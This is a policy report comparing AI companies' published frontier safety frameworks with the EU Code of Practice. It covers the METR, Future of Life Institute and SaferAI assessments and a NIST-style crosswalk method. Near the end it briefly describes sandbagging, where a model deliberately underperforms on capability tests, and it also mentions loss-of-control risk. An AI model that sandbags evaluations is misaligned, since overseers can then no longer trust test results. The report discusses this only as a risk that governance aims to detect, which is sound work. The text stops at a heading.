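# Comparing AI developers' safety frameworks with the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice: methods and limits

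## What are developer safety frameworks and the EU Code, and why compare them?

Several companies that build highly capable AI models publish policies for severe risks. These policies describe which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for, what it will do when a test finds one, and who in the company decides. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published in July 2025, sets out numbered requirements for managing such risks. Analysts take these requirements one at a time and judge how far each company's policy meets them. The comparison is imperfect because companies wrote their policies for other readers, some of them before the Code existed, and much of what the Code governs never becomes public.

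### Developer frameworks

In this report, a "developer framework" is a company's safety policy for frontier AI, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework or NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment. METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: the four above, plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

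A typical framework is a set of if-then promises. The company starts from threat models, which describe plausible ways an AI model could lead to catastrophe. The most common involve help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each threat model, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protection. It then runs evaluations, which test whether a model is near the threshold. If it is, the company has promised to apply safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run), and others limit what users can get out of the model once it is released. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops deployment and, in some frameworks, development too. Governance clauses specify who oversees this process and how the company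 may change the framework.

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before deployment. A model reaches "Critical" when it poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model.

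The frameworks differ in which parts they include. METR found deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and an update procedure in all twelve, and security for model weights in eleven. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, eight give them for halting development, and only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. These counts show only whether a clause is present, not how strong it is.

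The AI Seoul Summit did much to spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced there that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

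The text, available in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also outlines what a framework should contain. A company should set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it chose them. It should describe how it will keep risk below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also agreed to be publicly transparent about implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

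The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and the results were uneven. Four more organisations joined later, bringing the total to twenty. As of December 2025, METR's tracker *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of them as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The practice began before the Seoul summit, as OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. The summit added a deadline and a common outline, which is probably one reason the twelve documents are similar enough to compare.

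### The Code and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Providers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and could spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

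Article 55 sets out the heavier duties briefly. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists what the provider must do, which includes assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents without undue delay, and keeping an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. Article 55 does not specify what a good assessment looks like or how much mitigation is enough. The Safety and Security chapter gives one detailed set of answers.

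The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. They wrote several drafts over nine months, with comments from providers, civil society and other specialists, and the Commission published the result on 10 July 2025. In a statement printed with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that they had drafted it for only about 5 to 15 providers, and that the computation threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. The Code's two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of general-purpose models and are not included in these comparisons.

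The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that signing is voluntary and the Code is not legally binding. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and adhere to it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission will focus its enforcement for these companies on whether they follow the Code. A provider that does not sign has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

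Signing the Code does not prove compliance, though. *Article 55* grants a presumption of conformity (the regulator starts by assuming that the company complies) only to companies that follow European harmonised standards, and only for the duties those standards cover. Until such a standard exists, it allows companies to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter, and any signatory may withdraw at any time.

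In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It named xAI separately as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not show which chapters each of the 21 accepted. Many of them are small firms, and the safety chapter may have no practical effect on them because it covers only models with systemic risk. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation.

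The companies that have published frameworks and those that have signed the Code overlap only in part. Of the twelve companies on METR's list, seven have signed at least the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and G42 are not on the Commission's list. Mistral AI has signed the Code but had not published a framework when METR last counted. Comparing Meta's framework with the Code can still be informative, but it cannot show that Meta broke a promise, because Meta declined to sign the Code.

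The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the AI Office's new powers to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports.

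### The ten commitments

The Safety and Security chapter consists of ten commitments, which divide into 32 numbered measures. "Measure 4.1", for example, is the first measure under Commitment 4. In brief, a signatory undertakes to:

1. write, apply and update a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework, and give it to the AI Office;
2. identify the systemic risks of its model through a structured process, and write scenarios for each;
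3. analyse each risk with model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring after release;
4. set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed only if the model meets them;
5. put in place safety mitigations that hold up against people who try to defeat them;
6. protect the model and its infrastructure against theft, leaks and unauthorised access;
7. report to the AI Office on each model and its risks before placing it on the market;
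8. assign responsibility for systemic risk across the company, with the resources to match;
9. track serious incidents and report them to the authorities within set deadlines;
10. keep records of how it implements the chapter, and publish summaries where necessary.

The Code clearly resembles the Seoul outline, especially in Commitment 4. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of model capability or risk that help them decide whether a risk is acceptable. These tiers serve much the same purpose as the capability thresholds in developer frameworks. The Code is more detailed, requiring that the tiers be measurable, that at least one lie above what the model has reached, and that the company leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures in its safeguards.

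The Code also gives companies less choice than the Seoul text, which let each company decide which severe risks its framework covered. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must deal with four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other risks.

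### Which documents the public can read

The word "framework" easily leads to mistakes in comparisons, because a company may have both a published policy and a similarly named document that it gives to the AI Office. The Code adds a Model Report about a particular model.

| Document | What it covers | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer framework | The company's policy for severe risks | Anyone | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
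| Safety and Security Framework | A signatory's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the company's approval | At most a summary, under the conditions of Measure 10.2 |
| Model Report | A given model's risks, test results and safeguards, and the reasons for proceeding | The AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market | At most a summary, under the conditions of Measure 10.2 |

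A company can use one text as both its developer framework and its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. But the Code requires some content that is not among METR's nine common elements. For example, Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached, and to give the assumptions behind the estimate.

The Model Report goes into more depth, with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also contains all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. A signatory must, with some exceptions, update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

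Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, but a published Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and mitigations. Signatories need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already met the Code's criteria. If all their models qualify, they need not publish a Framework summary either. Measure 3.5 separately requires signatories to publish the criteria they use to select independent external evaluators for monitoring after release. The AI Office receives the full documents and the records behind them.

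An outside analyst therefore usually works from the developer's framework and whatever summaries exist. If these lack a required element, the company may have neglected it or put it in a document that only the AI Office can read.

### What a crosswalk is

Analysts usually make the comparison with a crosswalk, a table that links the provisions of one document to those of another and shows how they relate. One column lists the Code's measures, often split into smaller parts, a second lists any corresponding clauses in a developer's framework, and a third records whether the analyst judges the match to be full, partial or absent.

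Harmful manipulation is a simple example of a row in a comparison table. The Code requires at least one measurable risk tier for it. METR's list of the threats each framework covered in December 2025 includes harmful manipulation for Google DeepMind, so the analyst has a clause to examine. For OpenAI, it lists biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so the manipulation cell stays empty. The empty cell reflects only OpenAI's published framework. OpenAI has signed the Code and may have defined a manipulation tier in the Framework it gives to the AI Office.

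Companies use crosswalk tables to find gaps in their own policies. The closest thing to official encouragement is the European Commission's suggestion that providers that have not signed the Code carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the Code's. The AI Office then reads the resulting table. Regulators can also make their own tables to decide what to ask a company about.

Civil society groups and researchers make related comparisons using other criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies of twelve developers, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares such policies with international risk management standards. The Code appeals to them because it provides a single, detailed list against which to compare companies' very different documents, and because it is tied to a law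 with penalties.

A crosswalk does not establish legal compliance. The binding duty is in Article 55 of the Act, which a company can satisfy by adequate means other than the Code, so a gap against the Code is not necessarily a breach of the Act. Under *Article 55*, the Commission assesses whether a provider's alternative is adequate if the provider relies on neither the Code nor a harmonised standard. A full match with the Code does not prove compliance either, because signatories must carry out their Frameworks as well as write them.

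## Who has made these comparisons, and what did each one do?

METR, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI have each compared a set of developer frameworks, but none of these studies gives a verdict for every measure of the Code. METR looked first for what the companies' policies had in common and later added extracts from the Code. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, listed the Code's measures in the first column of its tables, then asked experts for a single grade per company. SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, scored the policies in the most detail but used criteria other than the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published documents linking their own policies to new legal requirements.

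### What the policies have in common

METR looked for elements that recur across the companies' policies. It read the versions of the twelve policies current in December 2025, sorted the recurring clauses into nine elements, and quoted the companies' wording under each, usually with a page number. The report first appeared in August 2024, and the December 2025 edition also quotes the Code and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law that requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework.

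METR judges only whether each policy addresses a subject at all, and gives no scores. Its main finding, described above, is that three of the nine elements appear in all twelve policies. Nine policies also specify when or how often the company will run its evaluations.

METR counts capability thresholds as "present" for Microsoft, xAI and Magic, although the three companies define them differently. Microsoft describes four risk levels in words, and says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility. xAI uses numerical benchmarks. Magic offers levels that it calls illustrative, and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. METR quotes the companies, then prints part of the Code's Measure 4.1, which requires measurable tiers, and the corresponding clause of SB 53, which allows several tiers without requiring them. It leaves readers to judge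 whether Microsoft's verbal levels are measurable and whether Magic's illustrative ones would be enough.

METR also lists the threats that each policy covers, which readers can compare with the four risks named in the Code. Only Google DeepMind's entry contains a recognisable version of all four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and misalignment, which is close to loss of control. Of the other eleven entries, only NVIDIA's includes manipulation. Cohere's entry, which lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, is the furthest from the Code. Cohere has signed the Code, but it must address the four risks only if it has a model with systemic risk.

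Parts of the list are already out of date. METR's entry for Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but in April 2026 Meta published a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Another limit is that METR took its nine elements from the companies' policies, so the comparison has no row for a Code requirement that no company has written into a policy. METR (2025) started from the Code instead, using mainly its safety chapter, and secondarily the common elements, to write an example Safety and Security Framework for a hypothetical developer. The example has sections on "similarly safe or safer" models and on estimated timelines to higher risk tiers, which the nine elements leave out. It does not assess any company, and METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code, but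 it is useful for seeing what a company's older policy is likely to lack.

### The Code in the first column

The Future of Life Institute came closer to a crosswalk. Twice a year it publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades large AI companies in six domains. One of these is safety frameworks, which the index grades on how good they are as risk management. In November 2025 the institute prepared four sheets of evidence for this domain, on risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The first column of each sheet paraphrases measures from the Code. Eight more columns summarise what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have said or done on the same subject. Five of these companies had a framework, the newest being Google DeepMind's of 22 September 2025. The institute found none for the three Chinese companies.

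The Future of Life Institute (2025) fitted the Code's measures into rows taken from SaferAI's scheme for rating risk management. One row can therefore cover a large part of the Code. In the sheet on risk treatment, for example, Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, shares a cell with the whole of Commitment 6, on security. A single measure can also appear in several rows. Measure 8.1, which requires a signatory to assign responsibility for systemic risk, appears under decision making, advice and challenge, audit, and oversight, so a reader checking whether Meta's policy meets it has to combine information from four rows.

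Under the Code, someone such as a head of internal audit should assure the board that the company's processes for systemic risk are adequate. In its audit row, the Future of Life Institute reports no mention of audits in Meta's or xAI's framework. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it lists mainly audits of security controls, which are only part of what the measure covers. Anthropic had also promised a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it follows its own procedures. This is arguably closer to what the Code describes, but the institute put it in the transparency row, so an analyst who read only the audit row would underrate Anthropic's policy.

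The paraphrases also need checking. Measure 4.1, as METR quotes it, requires "systemic risk tiers" defined in terms of model capabilities. In its sheet on risk analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025) paraphrases this as "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". A company that has defined a tier still has to decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable. A policy that describes capability levels well but barely addresses whether their risks are acceptable could therefore match the original wording better than it matches the paraphrase.

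The Future of Life Institute also uses evidence from outside the frameworks named at the top of its columns. Google DeepMind's column names version 3.0 of its framework, but the entries on decision making and oversight come from version 2.0, as the institute indicates in the cells. Other entries draw on the system cards (safety reports that accompany a model's release) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Z.ai has no framework, but its column lists 20 to 30 technical safety staff and a written policy of notifying the regulator if a model exceeds an unacceptable level of risk. This evidence gives reviewers a fuller picture of each company, but it also means that a filled cell does not always correspond to a clause in the named policy.

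Experts then graded each company on the whole domain. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), only Meta's framework had outcome-based thresholds, which start from the harm that a model could help to cause. The institute objected that Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high and left it unclear who makes the decisions. xAI had adopted numerical thresholds but covered few risks and did not specify which safeguards would apply when a model crossed a threshold.

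The summer edition of July 2026 keeps the Code column. The Future of Life Institute added Mistral AI, bringing the number of companies to nine. It also added provisions from three American state laws: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral AI an F. The panel has seven reviewers, not all of whom grade every domain. Each reviewer decides which indicators matter most, and the institute averages their grades.

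The Future of Life Institute gives reviewers the mapping as background and does not tie any grade to it, so these grades do not measure compliance with the Code. Mistral AI has signed the Code but received an F, mainly because it has not published a framework. The evidence did not include anything it may have given the AI Office in confidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework either, but reviewers gave them some credit for their dedicated safety teams.

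The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades for comparing policies with the Code. The reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and threat models. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic still got the best grade in the domain despite this criticism. The exact wording of a pause clause matters a good deal because, under Commitment 4, a signatory proceeds only if the model meets its criteria for acceptable risk.

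### A yardstick from other industries

SaferAI's December 2025 study, mentioned earlier, compares twelve developers' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 criteria adapt principles from those industries to advanced AI. They fall into the same four groups as the Future of Life Institute's sheets, and the groups are weighted equally. SaferAI scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, giving 780 scores in total. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI also published its reasons, so readers can look up the clause behind a score.

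The researchers read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers. This was a change from SaferAI's first round in 2024, so comparing scores across the two rounds is risky. They reasoned that a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a model card may record something the company did once. Companies also publish very different amounts, and a wider search could favour those that publish most. The Future of Life Institute made the opposite choice, which is one reason SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind and the institute's reviewers put it behind.

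All twelve companies scored low, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest over G42, whose framework it had helped to write. The companies did worst on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk is tolerable and turning that into thresholds. Ten of the twelve scored below 22% in this area.

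SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing clause for each criterion, whichever company had written it. The study gives this score as 51% in its body and 54% in its abstract. Either figure is nearly triple the typical company's score but still far below what SaferAI considers good practice. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that an earlier round, in July 2025, also used 65 criteria and reached a similar conclusion.

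SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic's policy does not mean that the policy meets 34% of the Code. SaferAI weighted its criteria by how important it thought each one was, and a strong result on one can offset a weak result on another. The Code does not allow this offsetting, because a signatory undertakes all ten commitments. SaferAI also set a high standard to show the gap between AI companies and industries with decades of experience, so a policy could satisfy the Code and still score poorly.

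The reverse can happen on individual points. SaferAI's criteria require a company to define the most risk it is willing to accept, which it can do with a qualitative scenario. That scenario might earn full marks from SaferAI but not be measurable enough for the Code's Measure 4.1.

The study is more useful for showing an analyst where to look. SaferAI notes that its criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions and suggests a proper mapping as future work. For example, Measure 3.2 states that evaluations should include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and SaferAI has a similar criterion for finding new kinds of risk, on which no company scored above 10%. A company may run such tests without promising them in its framework, so the scores do not establish whether it meets the measure. They do suggest that an analyst will find little public text for this measure.

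The Future of Life Institute's assessment is not fully independent of SaferAI's. The institute says its safety-framework domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own panel does the grading. If SaferAI overlooked a clause, the panel may never have seen it. Agreement between the two on which developers lead and which trail is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

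### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published about themselves

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company's alignment with the Code in general terms. It was published on 31 July, two days before the Commission could begin to enforce the duties. OpenAI points to its testing before release, system cards, use of outside testers, and Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It links none of these practices to a numbered measure, so an outsider cannot tell which requirements OpenAI believes it has met, or under which clause. OpenAI also mentions two frameworks that support this work, the Preparedness Framework and a newer Frontier Governance Framework.

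OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* matters more for a comparison than its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law. It serves as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires, and it covers all four risks that the Code names. OpenAI describes it as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", which is the company's own claim and not a regulator's finding. An analyst also needs to read the Preparedness Framework, because it remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach and includes internal practices that, according to OpenAI, go beyond current law.

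This affects the previous section's example of harmful manipulation, where OpenAI's cell stayed empty. The cell is also empty in the Future of Life Institute's summer sheet, which lists only the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 at the head of OpenAI's column, although OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework six days before the evidence cut-off. An analyst making the table today could examine that framework, but the cell would not automatically be a full match, because a document can cover a risk without setting a measurable tier for it.

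Anthropic also has two documents, and the result depends on which one the analyst reads. The Future of Life Institute reports that version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for CBRN weapons, sabotage by the model and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026 covers all four of the Code's risks and gives figures for the scale of harm, such as more than 50 deaths from a single incident or a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic presented the compliance framework as its response to SB 53, but the framework's list of risks fits the Code much better than the Responsible Scaling Policy's list does.

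The institute used both documents in its summer sheets. SaferAI knew of the compliance framework, which had first appeared in December 2025, but scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. That choice was reasonable for judging Anthropic's risk management, but in a comparison with the Code it would omit the document that most closely matches the Code's risk coverage. Anthropic also replaced version 2.2 with a new Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so SaferAI's 34% score applies to a version that is no longer in force.

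Anthropic wrote in its statement on the Code that the Safety and Security Frameworks the Code requires build on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since the Code and the companies' policies share the outline agreed in Seoul. This makes a crosswalk harder to interpret, because a close match may mean that a company changed its policy to meet the Code, or that the Code's drafters adopted a practice the company already had. Comparing policy versions from before and after July 2025 can help show which happened.

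### Other comparisons

This list is incomplete. Other signatories may have published documents like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and companies may hold unpublished gap analyses. The Future of Life Institute names several related projects, including AI Lab Watch (Zach Stein-Perlman's evaluation of how companies work to avert catastrophic risks) and a September 2025 OECD report on what companies disclosed under a voluntary G7 scheme. It also notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores above, which come from the December 2025 study, may be out of date.

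| Comparison | Question | Documents and date | Unit | Verdict | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | What do the policies share? | 12 policies, December 2025 | Nine common elements | Present or absent | Three elements appear in all 12 policies |
| Future of Life Institute, winter | How good are the frameworks as risk management? | Five policies and other company material, November 2025 | Topics from SaferAI's scheme, beside Code measures | Expert grade for the domain | Meta's trigger is too high; xAI's thresholds lack specified safeguards |
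| Future of Life Institute, summer | The same | Policies, other public material and a survey, to 3 June 2026 | The same, with state laws added | Expert grade for the domain | From B− (Anthropic) to F (DeepSeek, Mistral AI) |
| SaferAI | How do the frameworks compare with risk management in other industries? | 12 policies, December 2025 | 65 weighted criteria | Score from 0 to 100% | 34% for Anthropic, 8% for Cohere, median 18% |
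| OpenAI | How do its practices align with EU rules? | Its own policies and practices, July 2026 | Broad topics | Company's own description | Claims alignment without going measure by measure |

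## How is a policy clause matched to a requirement in the Code?

An analyst who wants a verdict on every measure of the Code has to build the table row by row. Detailed guidance comes from cybersecurity, where organisations often need to know how far meeting one standard helps them meet another. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe the method of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote the method for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other subjects.

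One criticism of such mappings is that many link two provisions without saying how they are related. A table might link a company's clause on thresholds to Measure 4.1, for example, but the reader would still have to study both texts to learn whether the clause meets the measure, covers half of it or only shares its subject. NIST calls a link of this kind a "concept crosswalk". In this report, a crosswalk also states how the two provisions are related.

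### Choosing the documents and splitting the measures

Scarfone and colleagues advise analysts to first write down who will use the table and why, which kinds of provision it will compare and in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. One sentence can be enough: "Policy researchers need to know which parts of Measure 4.1 each company's public policy met on 1 October 2026." A company's lawyers, who want to find every gap, would need a longer table than a journalist comparing pause clauses.

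The analyst then chooses the documents and the version of each. OpenAI and Anthropic both have two relevant public documents, so the table needs a column for each document or a note on which one it leaves out. For the Code, the analyst uses the final English version of July 2025. The Code is officially published only in English, and the translations on the Future of Life Institute's site are AI-generated. For each policy, the analyst records the title, version number and date, and saves a copy.

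The analyst next splits each measure into sub-requirements. NIST's guidance warns against always working at the lowest level, because a document with a thousand small provisions may take more time than the result is worth. The Code is short enough to split finely, at least for the measures that matter most to the analyst. If Measure 4.1 had a single row, most companies would probably get a partial match, and the table would not show that they fall short on different parts.

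Splitting a measure into rows also means deciding what counts as a requirement. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that hold up under adversarial pressure, then lists eight examples, such as filtering training data and limiting access to vetted users. A signatory could use other mitigations and still comply, so the examples should not have their own rows. Measure 3.5 is less clear-cut because a signatory's monitoring after release must "take into account" eleven listed methods but does not have to use them all.

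Some duties apply only under certain conditions. Commitment 6, on security, exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The table needs a column for such conditions, or the analyst will record gaps where the company has no duty.

### Searching the policies

Keyword searches work badly because each company uses its own terms. The closest equivalent to the Code's "systemic risk tier" is a "Critical Capability Level" at Google DeepMind, a "capability threshold" at OpenAI and a "risk level" at Microsoft. The analyst therefore has to read each policy in full, including the footnotes.

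Relevant clauses can be in a framework's tables or footnotes and may not use the Code's wording, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin that allows for, among other things, tests that understate what a model can do. One relevant clause is in OpenAI's table of research topics, under "sandbagging", which means that a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use. OpenAI would respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. A search for "safety margin" would miss this clause. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it will use biological evaluations as indicators for its whole biological and chemical category. A model could therefore get a rating that covers chemical weapons without a separate test for them, which matters when judging whether the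 tiers are measurable.

### Starting from the Code or from the policies

Starting from the Code reveals gaps in a policy. Measure 1.1, for example, requires a signatory to describe whether outside actors, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed with a model, and if so by what process. The analyst gives this requirement its own row, which stays empty until someone finds a matching clause in the policy.

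METR's list, which comes from the policies, has no row for the requirement in Measure 1.1. The nearest element is accountability, which covers internal and external oversight in general. An analyst could mark accountability as present for all twelve companies without noticing the narrower requirement.

A comparison that starts from the policies can include clauses that the Code does not explicitly require. Six of the twelve policies that METR read cover automated AI research or self-improvement, which is not one of the Code's four named risks. A table with one row for each named risk would leave these clauses out.

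The policies also define their own scope. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. This may help explain why its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for manipulation, since that harm can build up slowly. An analyst who looks only for a manipulation tier would miss this possible explanation.

Scarfone and colleagues suggest examining pairs in both directions, even when the finished table will show only one. In a comparison with the Code, an analyst could first fill in the rows starting from the Code, then reread each policy and check every paragraph not cited in any row.

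### Naming the relation

NIST offers several sets of relations. The one from set theory, which has five types, best fits a search for gaps. In the table below, each relation runs from the policy clause to the Code's requirement.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both have the same content | The Code requires tiers defined in terms of model capabilities, and Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as capability levels |
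| Subset | The requirement contains everything in the clause, and more | OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, while the Code's named risk also includes radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Superset | The clause contains everything in the requirement, and more | The Code requires a high-level description of the mitigations for a tier. OpenAI gives one for its High cyber level and adds a promise to contribute to cyberdefence policy |
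| Overlap | Each has some content that the other lacks | OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds address faster AI research as well as the loss of human control, while the Code's loss-of-control risk is not limited to self-improvement |
| None | They share no content | Cohere's clause on child sexual exploitation and the Code's requirement for a cyberattack tier |

A single policy can relate to the same requirement in different ways at different risk levels. OpenAI describes the safeguards for its High cyber level, but for the Critical level it promises, in its April 2025 text, only to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The policy is therefore a superset of the requirement in Measure 1.1 at the High level, while at the Critical level the required description is still to be written. OpenAI does mention nuclear and radiological threats, but as a research category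 without thresholds, so its policy still counts as a subset on that point.

The analyst must also record the direction of the comparison, because swapping the two documents turns a subset into a superset. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Barrett, Keller and colleagues, 2024) calls the document used as the basis for comparison the "focal document" and the other the "reference document". When the analyst checks a framework for gaps against the Code, the Code is the focal document.

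NIST asks for a rationale for each relation, which can be wording, meaning or effect. In an example from its guidance, two frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences overlap in wording, and they are equal in meaning if the two words refer to the same people. Wording is of little use for comparing policies with the Code, because the companies did not set out to copy it, so comparisons usually rely on meaning. Effect is harder to judge from a published policy, because it depends on how similar the results would be if someone carried out both provisions.

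"Overlap" is the least informative verdict. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the five set relations for documents that mostly match or contain one another, such as two editions of a standard. Developer frameworks and the Code are less alike, so the analyst should expect many overlaps and explain in each cell what the two texts share and what is missing.

The set relations also have no label for a contradiction. NIST's alternative scheme, which describes how one provision helps to achieve another, includes the relation "contrary". This label could be useful for xAI's policy. As quoted by the Future of Life Institute, xAI argues there that the expected benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The two may conflict, depending on whether a signatory may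 count benefits when deciding what is acceptable, and recording only an overlap would hide this problem.

"None" describes a particular clause and requirement, whereas an empty cell means the analyst found no relevant clause anywhere in the document. The analyst should therefore record which documents they searched.

### Recording and checking the verdict

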